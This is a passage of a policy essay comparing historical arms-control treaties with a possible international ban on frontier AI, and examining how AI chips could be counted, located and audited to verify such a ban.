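President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972, with no inspectors. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares biological and chemical weapons with nuclear weapons and AI, offers a general explanation for this kind of restraint. It argues that states lose little by giving up biological and chemical weapons because they are unreliable, hard to control and often less effective than conventional ones.

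The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention. Within a few years it was running a secret biological weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people, much of it behind a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. A defector described the programme to British intelligence in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

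The United States mostly wanted to be rid of biological weapons, while the Soviet Union still valued them, so the Biological Weapons Convention had opposite effects in the two countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares the convention's verification problems with those of military AI, and warns that limits nobody can check may add little security. A ban on frontier AI would face a similar problem, since a laboratory making vaccines can look much like one making weapons, and a data centre looks the same from outside whatever its chips are doing.

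The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 came after Iraq had gassed Iranian soldiers and its own Kurdish citizens, and after the Cold War had ended. Its inspectors visit military sites and ordinary chemical factories. Chemical companies joined trial inspections before governments settled the text, and the main American industry association lobbied the Senate to ratify it. By 2023 the members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats this convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as the strongest precedents for AI. The chemical convention has the advantage of involving a large private industry that stayed in business.

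Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can still cheat. Syria joined in 2013, and international investigators later found that its forces had used sarin again in 2017. Any member may demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member country, but none has taken place, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). An equally strong clause in an AI treaty could also go unused, because a government that demands an inspection risks a diplomatic crisis if the inspectors find nothing.

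### The nuclear freeze and the missiles in Europe

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying a new missile that could hit any city in Western Europe. In 1979 NATO responded by planning to station American missiles there and offering talks. Hundreds of thousands of Europeans marched against the plan. In the United States, the nuclear freeze campaign called on both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Up to a million people rallied for disarmament in New York in June 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution the following year.

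In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the two countries destroyed all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, nearly 2,700 in total. Scholars disagree about how much credit the protesters deserve.

Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the worldwide movement against nuclear weapons, argues that popular pressure pushed Reagan into negotiating, though he had come to office hostile to arms control. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf studied American decisions to open arms talks under several presidents and also found that protest helped get governments to negotiate. On the Soviet side, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista traces some of Gorbachev's decisions to scientists who had kept up contacts with Western colleagues for years.

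There is also a good case against crediting the freeze campaign with the treaty. The freeze never became policy. NATO installed its missiles in 1983 despite the marches, Reagan won 49 states in 1984, and the campaign had faded by the time he signed the treaty. Supporters of Reagan's approach say the new missiles gave Gorbachev a reason to bargain. The political scientist Beth Fischer dates Reagan's change of tone to January 1984, before Gorbachev took power, and attributes it mainly to Reagan's own fear of nuclear war after several alarming events in late 1983. One of these was a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. The film came out of the same public anxiety as the freeze campaign, so it is hard to separate the effect of Reagan's fear from that of public pressure.

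Protest seems to have helped start the talks and make arms control popular. There is much less evidence that it determined what the treaty said or when the two sides signed it, and the freeze campaigners had asked for something different. The treaty also depended on a new leader in Moscow, whom American voters had no part in choosing. An AI treaty would likewise depend on leaders in Beijing, whom marchers in London or Washington have no part in choosing.

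In 1972 the Soviet Union refused inspectors because it feared espionage, so the first agreements limiting long-range missiles relied on satellites and other remote surveillance. Under the 1987 treaty, each country let up to 30 of the other's inspectors live beside a missile factory and check what came out of the gates. The inspectors had an X-ray scanner for difficult cases, but mostly they looked at things and measured them, which they could have done in 1972, so Moscow's attitude had changed much more than the technology.

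*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that effective verification has helped bring about past agreements. It probably helped with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the Senate approved by 93 votes to 5 but might have resisted without inspections. Verification did not keep the treaty in force, however. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a prohibited missile, and Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring had worked well enough. Russia denied the accusation and kept the missile, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

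### Bans without the main military powers

Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. The campaign showed journalists and officials what mines did to farmers and children long after a war ended. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate outside the usual UN disarmament forum, where any major power could have blocked the talks. In December 1997, 122 states signed the resulting treaty. The political scientist Richard Price credits the campaign with turning a weapon that most armies used routinely into one that many governments were ashamed of.

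The Mine Ban Treaty has no permanent inspectors, and the campaigners who pushed for it publish a yearly report on who is complying. Members have destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined, although the United States exported no mines for three decades until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. The following year Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving. They had given up mines when they felt safe, but changed their minds after Russia invaded Ukraine.

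Campaigners used the same approach for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017. It came into force in 2021, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined. Supporters hope it will gradually make owning the weapons shameful. That might take a very long time, and an AI treaty on this model would leave the American and Chinese companies at the frontier free to continue their work in the meantime. Such a treaty could still deprive them of foreign customers, talent and places to build. But the landmine campaign had a much easier task, because armies could manage with other weapons.

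### The ozone layer and the pandemic agreement

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful treaty on this list. It restricts CFCs, a family of industrial gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans. Chemists had warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments first agreed to cut CFC production and later to end it. Every country has joined the treaty, and production of the chemicals it controls has fallen by about 99 percent.

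According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the United States was so keen to cut CFCs because its officials expected to prevent enough skin cancers to make the cuts worthwhile even if no other country joined. In the terms of the earlier race model, stopping was the best choice whatever the others did, so there was no dilemma. Companies such as DuPont could also sell substitutes. Compliance was fairly easy to check because CFCs collect in the air. In 2018 scientists noticed unexpected emissions of one CFC. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and saw emissions fall again after the authorities cracked down. A secret training run leaves no similar trace in the atmosphere, and a company that gives up frontier AI has no equally profitable substitute to sell.

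COVID-19 killed millions of people and disrupted nearly every country, so governments had more reason than usual to cooperate when they began negotiating a pandemic agreement. The World Health Assembly adopted it in May 2025 by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, after the United States had left the talks. The text says that the World Health Organization cannot order lockdowns or vaccinations. Negotiators postponed one of the hardest questions, how countries would share samples of dangerous viruses and the vaccines that companies make from them, to a separate annex. This should worry campaigners who expect an AI disaster to produce a strong treaty, because people who live through the same catastrophe can still disagree about how to prevent the next one.

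### Baker's lessons for AI

Baker asked whether an AI agreement would be harder to verify than existing nuclear agreements. The study considers rules on very large training runs, verified through the chips. Baker did most of the work as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. The study compares inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, checks on American and Russian missiles, and the monitoring of nuclear tests. In each of these areas, the strongest system in wide use had no known major failure, although the weaker earlier systems had several.

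That is encouraging, but Baker counts at most a few serious attempts to cheat under each of the strong systems. A system that catches only half of all violations would still catch three out of three attempts one time in eight (0.5³ = 0.125). The public would also not know about an attempt that succeeded, though Baker points out that states usually want others to know they have nuclear weapons, because secret weapons deter nobody. A company or government secretly building superintelligence might have no such reason to reveal it.

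AI companies and governments would probably object first that inspectors could steal secrets. Nuclear negotiators dealt with more serious secrecy concerns. The superpowers told each other where their missile bases were, and under New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range weapons, inspectors counted warheads through soft covers that hid their design. Money is a smaller obstacle. The International Atomic Energy Agency budgeted about $150 million for verification in 2022, and Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting AI data centres would cost about the same or less. That estimate needs updating because the industry has since grown enormously, but even ten times as much would be little for the governments and companies involved.

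Baker also found that every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one. International inspectors began with research reactors, moved on to all declared plants in the 1960s and 1970s, and gained broad powers to look for secret ones only in the 1990s. The superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before inspections of the long-range missiles on which their security depended. Baker therefore advises starting with an incomplete system for AI. The study also calls for ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets.

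Baker argues that with both preparations in place, the foreseeable problems would be no harder than those that nuclear negotiators solved, but calls the preparations "tall orders". Nuclear inspections also took more than thirty years to expand from research reactors to secret plants, and a ban on superintelligence may have far less time.

### How AI differs from weapons

Nuclear missiles earn nobody any money, and the superpowers could destroy thousands of them without taking away anything the public used. AI companies, by contrast, sell their models to ordinary people and businesses, and a ban on stronger models would deprive investors of profits and patients of possible cures. The chemical industry accepted inspections because its products stayed legal. A ban on frontier AI could offer companies something similar by leaving today's models in service, but they would still have to give up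 the product they expect to be worth most.

Limits on warheads were also easier to accept because extra warheads eventually stop being useful. Zaidi and Dafoe explain that a country that can strike back after any attack gains little from building more. They see no obvious plateau like this for AI. A government that expects each improvement to bring more power has a stronger reason both to refuse a limit and to break one.

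Software also makes AI harder to control than missiles, because better algorithms make the same chips more dangerous. Anyone who steals a finished model can easily copy it, which isn't true of a warhead. Inspectors looking for a secret nuclear plant can sometimes find particles of enriched uranium nearby, but Baker knows of nothing comparable for AI. Inspectors could also see a great deal that has nothing to do with the treaty, because banks, hospitals and armies use the same chips.

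Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built the first atomic bombs. Private ownership doesn't rule out inspections, since inspectors already visit privately owned nuclear and chemical plants. A larger problem is that nobody has seen a superintelligence kill anyone. Several works in Hatz's review contrast the lack of agreement about AI's dangers with the reaction to Hiroshima.

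AI is easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, while many countries mine uranium and run nuclear plants. Hatz reports that several researchers want to apply the logic of uranium controls to the chip supply chain. Hatz also argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where it fails, because negotiators who know that a familiar method will not work for AI can avoid relying on it.

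### The end of New START

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they discussed a possible replacement. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) says that President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep to the old limits, and that no negotiations had begun by December. The American government wants any new agreement to include China.

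Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and Putin said the statement would not force countries to comply. They made little progress on actual reductions. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that when he asked China to stop building nuclear weapons, China asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 of its own. However, Xi left out China's usual condition that the other two must make deep cuts before it joins any talks.

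According to the same article, China and the United States last held talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. An AI agreement between them could also break down over Taiwan, however good its inspections were. The United States and Russia let the last limits on their nuclear weapons lapse, even though their officials know better than anyone how to verify such limits.

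### Patterns across ten cases

| Agreement | Alarm beforehand | Did the main powers join? | How others could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Hiroshima | No agreement | International control of plants | Arms race |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Fallout; Cuban crisis | Not France or China | Remote detection | Members tested underground instead |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Cuban crisis | Yes, France and China in 1992 | Inspectors | No member acquired a bomb; several tried |
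| Biological weapons, 1972 | No single event | Yes, China in 1984 | No formal means | Large secret Soviet programme |
| Medium-range missiles, 1987 | War scares; protests | Yes | Inspectors and satellites | Missiles destroyed; treaty ended in 2019 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Ozone hole | Yes | National reports; air measurements | Near-total phase-out |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Iraqi gas attacks | Yes | Inspectors | Declared stocks destroyed; Syria cheated |
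| Landmines, 1997 | Civilian injuries | No | Reports by members and campaigners | Many mines destroyed; some members leaving |
| Nuclear weapon ban, 2017 | No single event | No | Inspectors, for states that join | No nuclear-armed state has joined |
| Pandemic agreement, 2025 | COVID-19 | Not the United States | Mostly national reports | Too early to say |

Most of these agreements followed an event that frightened people. The major powers gave up weapons they considered marginal, or kept enough other weapons to feel safe. They did not give up anything in these agreements that they believed would decide a war between them. A ban on superintelligence would require more of them, unless leaders come to believe that superintelligence would be as dangerous to its owner as to everyone else. Verification affected how much the parties were prepared to include, most clearly in 1963, but it seldom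 seems to have made them want an agreement.

Ten cases are too few to establish a general rule. Three yes-or-no factors, such as whether there was a recent scare, whether outsiders could check and whether the rivals were evenly matched, give eight combinations, or about one case for each. Governments also tend to negotiate about things they think they can verify, so inspected treaties may have worked well partly because they dealt with easier problems. The list leaves out technologies that governments abandoned without a treaty, including many national nuclear weapons programmes. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early nuclear years are a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome.

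A single case can still disprove a claim that something always happens. Rivals sometimes sign a treaty that neither can verify, as they did with the Biological Weapons Convention, though the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme shows the danger of relying on one. A network of sensors can detect nuclear tests, but too few of the required governments have ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty for it to enter into force. Campaigners persuaded most of the world's governments to join the landmine ban, but not the United States, Russia or China.

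## Finding and counting AI chips

Most people who have drawn up plans for a ban, including Scher and colleagues, would verify it by tracking AI chips, because chips are much easier to find than software. Few companies make these chips, so inspectors could count new ones at the factory, before anyone can hide them.

### From lithography machines to data centres

An AI chip passes through several companies on its way to a data centre, and inspectors could count something at each stage.

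| Stage | Who does it | What inspectors could count |
|---|---|---|
| Building the machines that print the finest circuits on silicon | ASML, in the Netherlands, alone | Machines delivered, and where they are |
| Making the logic, the part of the chip that calculates | TSMC, in Taiwan, for almost all advanced logic | Silicon wafers processed |
| Making stacks of very fast memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Stacks sold, and to whom |
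| Joining logic and memory (advanced packaging) | Mostly TSMC | Finished chips |
| Building chips into servers | Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo and others | Serial numbers |
| Installing and running the servers | Cloud companies, AI developers, governments | Chips in place |

Memory and packaging are probably the best production stages at which to count AI chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and fast memory in 2025, measured by value, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic. Much of the remaining logic goes into phones and ordinary computers, so a batch of AI chips could go unnoticed in a logic factory's totals much more easily than in packaging records.

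Inspectors could also check one company's records against another's. An H100 has five working stacks of memory. If memory makers reported selling five million stacks for H100s and the packaging plant reported only 900,000 finished chips, the plant would have to account for enough memory to make another 100,000.

Servers become harder to track after they leave their makers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the few major distributors sell to many small resellers around the world.

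### How many chips exist, and where

Between 2022 and the end of 2025, companies sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at the same rate, it would reach the equivalent of about 50 million H100s by the end of 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips, equivalent to 2 million H100s.

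Since 2022, 72 percent of this computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China made itself. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so they could supply most of the information governments need to declare.

Epoch traced 15.7 million of the roughly 20 million AI chips to the companies that owned them, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Epoch attributed another 1.1 million to China and could not assign the remaining 3.4 million to particular owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound because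 so little information about them is public.

A chip's location does not show who is using it. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that customers could rent about 9 million of the 20 million chips over the internet, so a Chinese company could train a model on chips in Texas. Detecting this would require checks on how the chips are used.

### Declaring, counting and sealing

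Each government would first order everyone in its territory to declare their AI chips, with serial numbers and addresses. Foreign inspectors would then visit the declared sites, count the chips, and install seals and cameras so that nobody could remove any unnoticed. Meanwhile, analysts would compare the declarations with the records of chipmakers, server builders and shippers. If a chip left the factory but appears in no declaration, its last known owner would have to explain whether it was broken, lost or hidden.

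Avellar and Grunewald describe the inspections in detail. They wrote for the American agency that enforces export controls, but they think the same methods could help monitor an international agreement. Before the visit, the site's owner sends inspectors an inventory, a floor plan and the names of the staff who will show them around. The inspectors check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips and photograph what they find.

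Inspectors cannot rely on serial numbers alone. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly replaced equipment that had already left with dummy servers bearing copied serial-number stickers. Inspectors can guard against this by switching chips on, because advanced AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key that a working chip can use to prove its identity.

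Random samples work well against large thefts and badly against small ones. If a fraction *f* of the declared chips are dummies and inspectors test *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one dummy is about

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them are fake. Inspectors who test 300 have a 95 percent chance of catching the fraud. If only 100 are fake, that chance falls to about 25 percent, and the inspectors would have to test about 3,000 chips to get back to 95 percent.

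Travel makes inspections expensive, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest alternatives to visiting in person. An inspector could pick a serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver that chip to a nearby office. This would cause little disruption, since data centres already replace chips that fail. Inspectors could also direct a tour by live video. AI can now generate convincing footage, so inspectors would need to make requests the staff could not have prepared for, such as opening a particular rack.

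### What a 3 percent error would hide

Even if a count found 97 percent of a country's chips, the missing 3 percent could be enough for a prohibited training run. The table below applies the national shares to the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. It assumes the same chip speed and 40 percent utilisation as the earlier examples. The two training runs are 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, and about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of the largest runs so far.

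| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the country (H100-equivalents) | 2 million | 14 million |
| Chips missed by a 3 percent error | 60,000 | 420,000 |
| Time for them to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | 12 hours | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Time for them to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 months | 5 weeks |

These times assume that the hidden chips all work together, which would be difficult if they were scattered around the country. Even so, inspectors would need a very accurate count, because a thousand H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. To be sure that China had hidden fewer than a thousand, inspectors would have to count its chips to within 0.05 percent. For the United States, the count would have to be accurate to within 0.007 percent, so China has at least as much reason as the United States to worry about a miscount.

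A higher limit would tolerate more hidden chips. If a treaty prohibited only training runs larger than any so far, a Chinese cheater with 60,000 hidden chips would need at least eight months to complete a prohibited run, and would have to keep it secret throughout. Counting chips is therefore far more useful for enforcing a limit at today's frontier than for enforcing one as low as MIRI proposes. A low limit has other advantages, but its supporters cannot rely on counting alone to enforce it.

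### Hunting for secret data centres

Sixty thousand H100s in one place would draw about 60 megawatts and need a great deal of cooling, and other countries could look for both directly. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small a data centre can get before it can no longer be detected this way.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and usually has larger cooling equipment than other buildings of its size. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100-equivalents fit into a shipping container and use about as much electricity as an ordinary business, of which there are millions. All of this applies when nobody is trying to hide the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think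 a determined state might conceal a site with 10,000 chips, and perhaps even one with 100,000, though that would be difficult.

A thousand chips could break MIRI's limit in a month while housed in a building that looks no different from a supermarket in satellite images. Partly for this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. It adds that several small data centres may be able to work together as one, and that the narrow chip supply chain is easier to monitor.

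Koopmanschap and Barten agree that searching for hidden sites is the hardest part of verification, but they believe the whole system depends on it, because without it inspectors monitor "only the compute that actors choose to show". Both sides have a point, because they are mostly talking about different chips. Inspectors can use factory records to track a chip made next year, but those records are much less help with one that a reseller sold for cash in 2024, so someone has to search for it.

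Investigators have sources besides satellites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that data centres need many specialised components, so the companies that supply them could reveal an undeclared site. Employees might also report one, particularly if governments offered protection and rewards. But small sites employ fewer people and leave fewer records.

Governments could avoid searching for existing chips by monitoring only new ones. This would be cheaper and less intrusive, and manufacturers could build in whatever security features the agreement required. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year and the total stock grew at the same rate, today's chips would make up only 16 percent of the stock after two years.

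But the old chips stay just as powerful as their share shrinks, and if the agreement limited production, their share would hardly shrink at all. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which operators had to replace only about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, more than 95 percent of a hidden stockpile would still work after ten years. An agreement meant to prevent dangerous training runs would therefore have to cover old chips as well as new ones, though monitoring new chips is a sensible place to start. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, if governments tracked every new chip, they would need to find the hidden old ones only once.

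### Chips that prove where they are

Between inspections, a trusted server could check a chip's location over the internet, using a technique called location attestation. The server, whose own location is known, sends the chip a random number and times the reply. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location.

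A slow reply is weak evidence of a chip's location, because the chip may be far away, the connection may be congested or indirect, or the owner may be delaying the reply on purpose. Estimates based on typical internet speeds can also be wrong if the chip uses an unusually fast private line. The method also depends on keeping the chip's key secret. If someone extracted the key, another computer near the server could answer in the chip's place, and the chip could be anywhere. Protecting the key from a company is already hard, and under a treaty the adversary might be a government with its own chip engineers.

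*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test of a method for locating rented chips without a built-in key. The method recognises each chip by small differences in circuit timing. The test placed one older Nvidia chip within 270 kilometres of its declared site and a newer one within 44 kilometres. That is precise enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait. The method is meant for owners who cooperate.

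Location attestation is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run the servers. Its main limitation is that a chip can respond only while it is switched on and connected. If a registered chip did not respond, that would be a good reason to send an inspector, but nobody would know to query a chip that was never registered.

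### What Nvidia has built and Congress may require

Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing optional location software of this kind. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location check for advanced AI chips sold abroad. A House committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. It was not yet law in early December, but AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reports that the House's annual defence bill now includes it and that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days.

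The industry has given mixed signals about whether it can comply. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster recalled Nvidia's representatives telling him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account.

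The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises more serious objections. It argues that location checks would be unreliable at scale and might give hackers a new way in. It compares them with the Clipper chip, a 1990s device that gave the American government access to encrypted phone calls until a researcher found a serious flaw in it. A location check reveals far less than a phone call, but any new software on millions of valuable chips needs careful testing.

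The bill may also achieve less than its name suggests. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the committee's version would let the Commerce Department rely on "periodic" audits of buyers, without location signals. An owner who knows the date of an audit can move chips beforehand. The department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement.

For an international ban, the bill's larger gap is that it covers only exported chips. Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States, and China would need some way to check those too. Congress would find such checks much harder to accept than export tracking, although the technology is the same.

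### What smuggling shows

The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022, but smuggling has shown how easily chips can escape controls that rely on paperwork. *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of the country's AI compute. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, put the number for 2024 alone at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips. Some buyers are open about their purchases. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in the purchasing records of Chinese universities and research institutes.

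The gap between Epoch's low and high estimates is 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than twenty times the 3 percent error in the example above. If China declared its chips, outsiders could not tell from existing records whether the declaration was complete.

Smuggling is a weaker argument against counting chips than it seems, partly because trade records sometimes expose it. Epoch found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The Chinese government now has little reason to help enforce American export rules, but if it signed an agreement, it could order every company and university to declare their chips. The United States would probably have to promise not to punish those who did, because a company that had bought smuggled chips would otherwise be safer keeping quiet.

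### Chips made in China

China also makes its own AI chips, mainly through Huawei. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. Its data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Even 4 percent of Nvidia's production is a lot of chips, at 400,000 H100-equivalents for every 10 million produced. Huawei's chips have also become more important in China since official Nvidia sales there paused. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia as the country's leading source of AI compute, at least by the chips' rated speeds.

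This weakens the case for relying on foreign companies' records, because they cover less and less of what China adds each year. Such records have also failed before. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. TSMC would have known how many chips it made for these customers, but not where the chips were really going.

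For now, Huawei's need for foreign memory lets outsiders roughly check how many chips it can make. They will lose that check if Chinese companies learn to make enough fast memory themselves. China would then have to let foreign inspectors into its chip factories, and it would presumably demand the same access to factories that supply the United States.

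## Checking what the chips are used for

An operator could break the agreement using chips that inspectors have already counted. MIRI's draft would let a data centre keep answering customers' questions with existing models, but the same chips could train a new model overnight, and the building would look no different. Giving inspectors full access would expose secrets, and switching the chips off would cut off customers, so researchers have proposed several methods of checking that would keep the chips running and reveal less.

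These methods rely on physical differences between training a model and using it to answer questions. To answer a question, chips run the model forwards once for each token (a word or part of a word) that it writes. In training, they also work backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, and then update the weights. The backward step takes about twice as many operations as the forward step. Chips that train a model together must also share these corrections, called gradients. These differences affect a chip's memory use, network traffic and electricity use.

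### Accounting for the chips' time

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) introduced the idea of auditing a data centre's computing much as accountants audit a company's books. The proposal has four steps.

1. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the weights in its memory and computes a hash, a short code that would change if any part of the copy did. The operator keeps the copy, and the inspectors need only the hash.
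2. The operator keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, look for signs of tampering, and collect the hashes.
4. The operator supplies the record behind each hash. A facility that both sides trust repeats short parts of the training to check that they produce the recorded weights. It tells the inspectors only whether the record is genuine and whether the run was legal.

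The copies have to come at random moments because an operator who knew the schedule could load innocent weights just beforehand.

Compute accounting extends this to everything the chips do. The operator declares all the work, inspectors verify samples of it, and the operator must then show that the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. At the 40 percent utilisation assumed earlier, a site with 100,000 H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, nearly 1,300 times MIRI's limit for a training run. The operator would have to account for more than 99.9 percent of the chips' time to rule out a prohibited run.

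Inspectors would not have to check much of the work themselves. If a share *f* of the records is false and inspectors check *n* of them at random, their chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, the same formula as for finding dummy chips.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of detecting false reporting in 0.1 percent of records, however many records there are. At the site with 100,000 H100s, 0.1 percent of a year's work is about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, just over MIRI's limit. So 3,200 checks a year would probably catch a hidden run there, if each record represented the same amount of computing. A site ten times as large could hide the same run in 0.01 percent of its records. The same number of checks would then have only a 27 percent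 chance of catching it, and inspectors would need about 32,000 checks to restore the 96 percent chance.

Inspecting the chips in person takes more people. Shavit considered a case with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting that run within a month, about 232 inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. For MIRI's lower limit and 50 million H100s, roughly today's world stock, the same formula gives 3.8 million chips a year and 3,800 inspectors.

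An operator could hide a training run by claiming that its chips were repeating calculations for a declared one. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that they can therefore perform many more operations than the declared run needs. Rerunning the same training also doesn't give exactly the same results, so checkers have to tolerate small differences, and a forger could try to stay within that tolerance. The two governments would also have to agree on a facility that neither could use to steal the other's models, which the same report calls "a tall order".

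Cankaya and colleagues would put the logging equipment at the data centre's connection to the outside world instead of on its chips. The device would compute a hash of everything that enters or leaves. Inspectors could later pick a hash, have the operator deliver the original data to a secure facility, and check whether the declared model produced the output in that data. The device would also scrub the timing and addressing of messages, because an operator could hide information in them. Optical splitters would let each side watch the other's equipment, so neither would have to trust a processor supplied by its rival.

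Such a device would not stop a secret training run, but it would make it hard to get the new model out or sell its answers. Someone could still carry the weights out on a disk, so the building would also need guards. Cankaya and colleagues think a few engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but so far it is only a design.

### Limiting the data that chips exchange

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by restricting the connections between chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. A group that size can run a very large model on its own, but the slow connections would make it hard to train one across several groups.

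Suppose a group of chips generates 100,000 tokens a second, at about 4 bytes each. That is 0.4 megabytes a second, so a limit of 1 megabyte a second would leave room for its answers. Groups working together to train a model with a trillion weights would have to exchange a gradient for every weight. At two bytes each, that is 2,000 gigabytes, which would take 23 days to send at the same limit. In ordinary training, the groups would have to do this after every update, and a large run takes many thousands of updates.

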